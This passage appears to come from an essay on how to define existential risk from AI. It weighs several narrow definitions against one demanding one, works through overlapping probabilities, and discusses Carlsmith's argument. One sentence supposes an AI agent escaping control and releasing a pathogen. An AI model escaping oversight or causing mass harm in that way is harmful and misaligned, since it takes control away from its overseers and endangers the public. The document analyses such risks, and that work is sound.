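The alternative is to use several narrow definitions and choose the one that fits the job. Cappelen and colleagues describe their taxonomy as "conceptual engineering", which means designing concepts to be useful instead of looking for the one correct meaning. They think different precise versions of "existential risk" can suit different purposes. Bales's three kinds of disempowerment show the advantage. A guaranteed supply of food and housing would protect people from much of what he calls incapacitation but wouldn't give them any say in the future of civilisation.

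Narrow definitions can overlap, though. If an AI agent escapes control and releases a pathogen, the disaster belongs under both loss of control and biological weapons. Suppose loss of control has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and biological weapons have a 3% chance, and both figures include the same 1% chance of a catastrophe that involves both. The total chance is 6%, but adding the two figures gives 7% because it counts the shared cases twice. Narrow definitions may also leave gaps, as with the would-be ruler whose AI never disobeys him. Having more definitions also makes it easier to swap one for another by mistake, although giving each its own name makes the mistake easier to notice.

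Several narrow definitions seem better for choosing precautions, because screening DNA orders and monitoring an AI agent are different jobs. The demanding definition is worth keeping for an argument about permanent loss of control, but it belongs in the conclusion. The early premises can be about narrower abilities that people can test, and a later premise can be that people could not stop a system with those abilities. Carlsmith's original argument has roughly this structure, so a reader can disagree with his 40% estimate without rejecting the rest.

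Cappelen and colleagues invite readers to substitute their own terms and remark that the stricter the notion of doom, the lower its probability. Likewise, a reader who adopts a stricter meaning of "powerful" has to lower the probability that anyone will build such a system.
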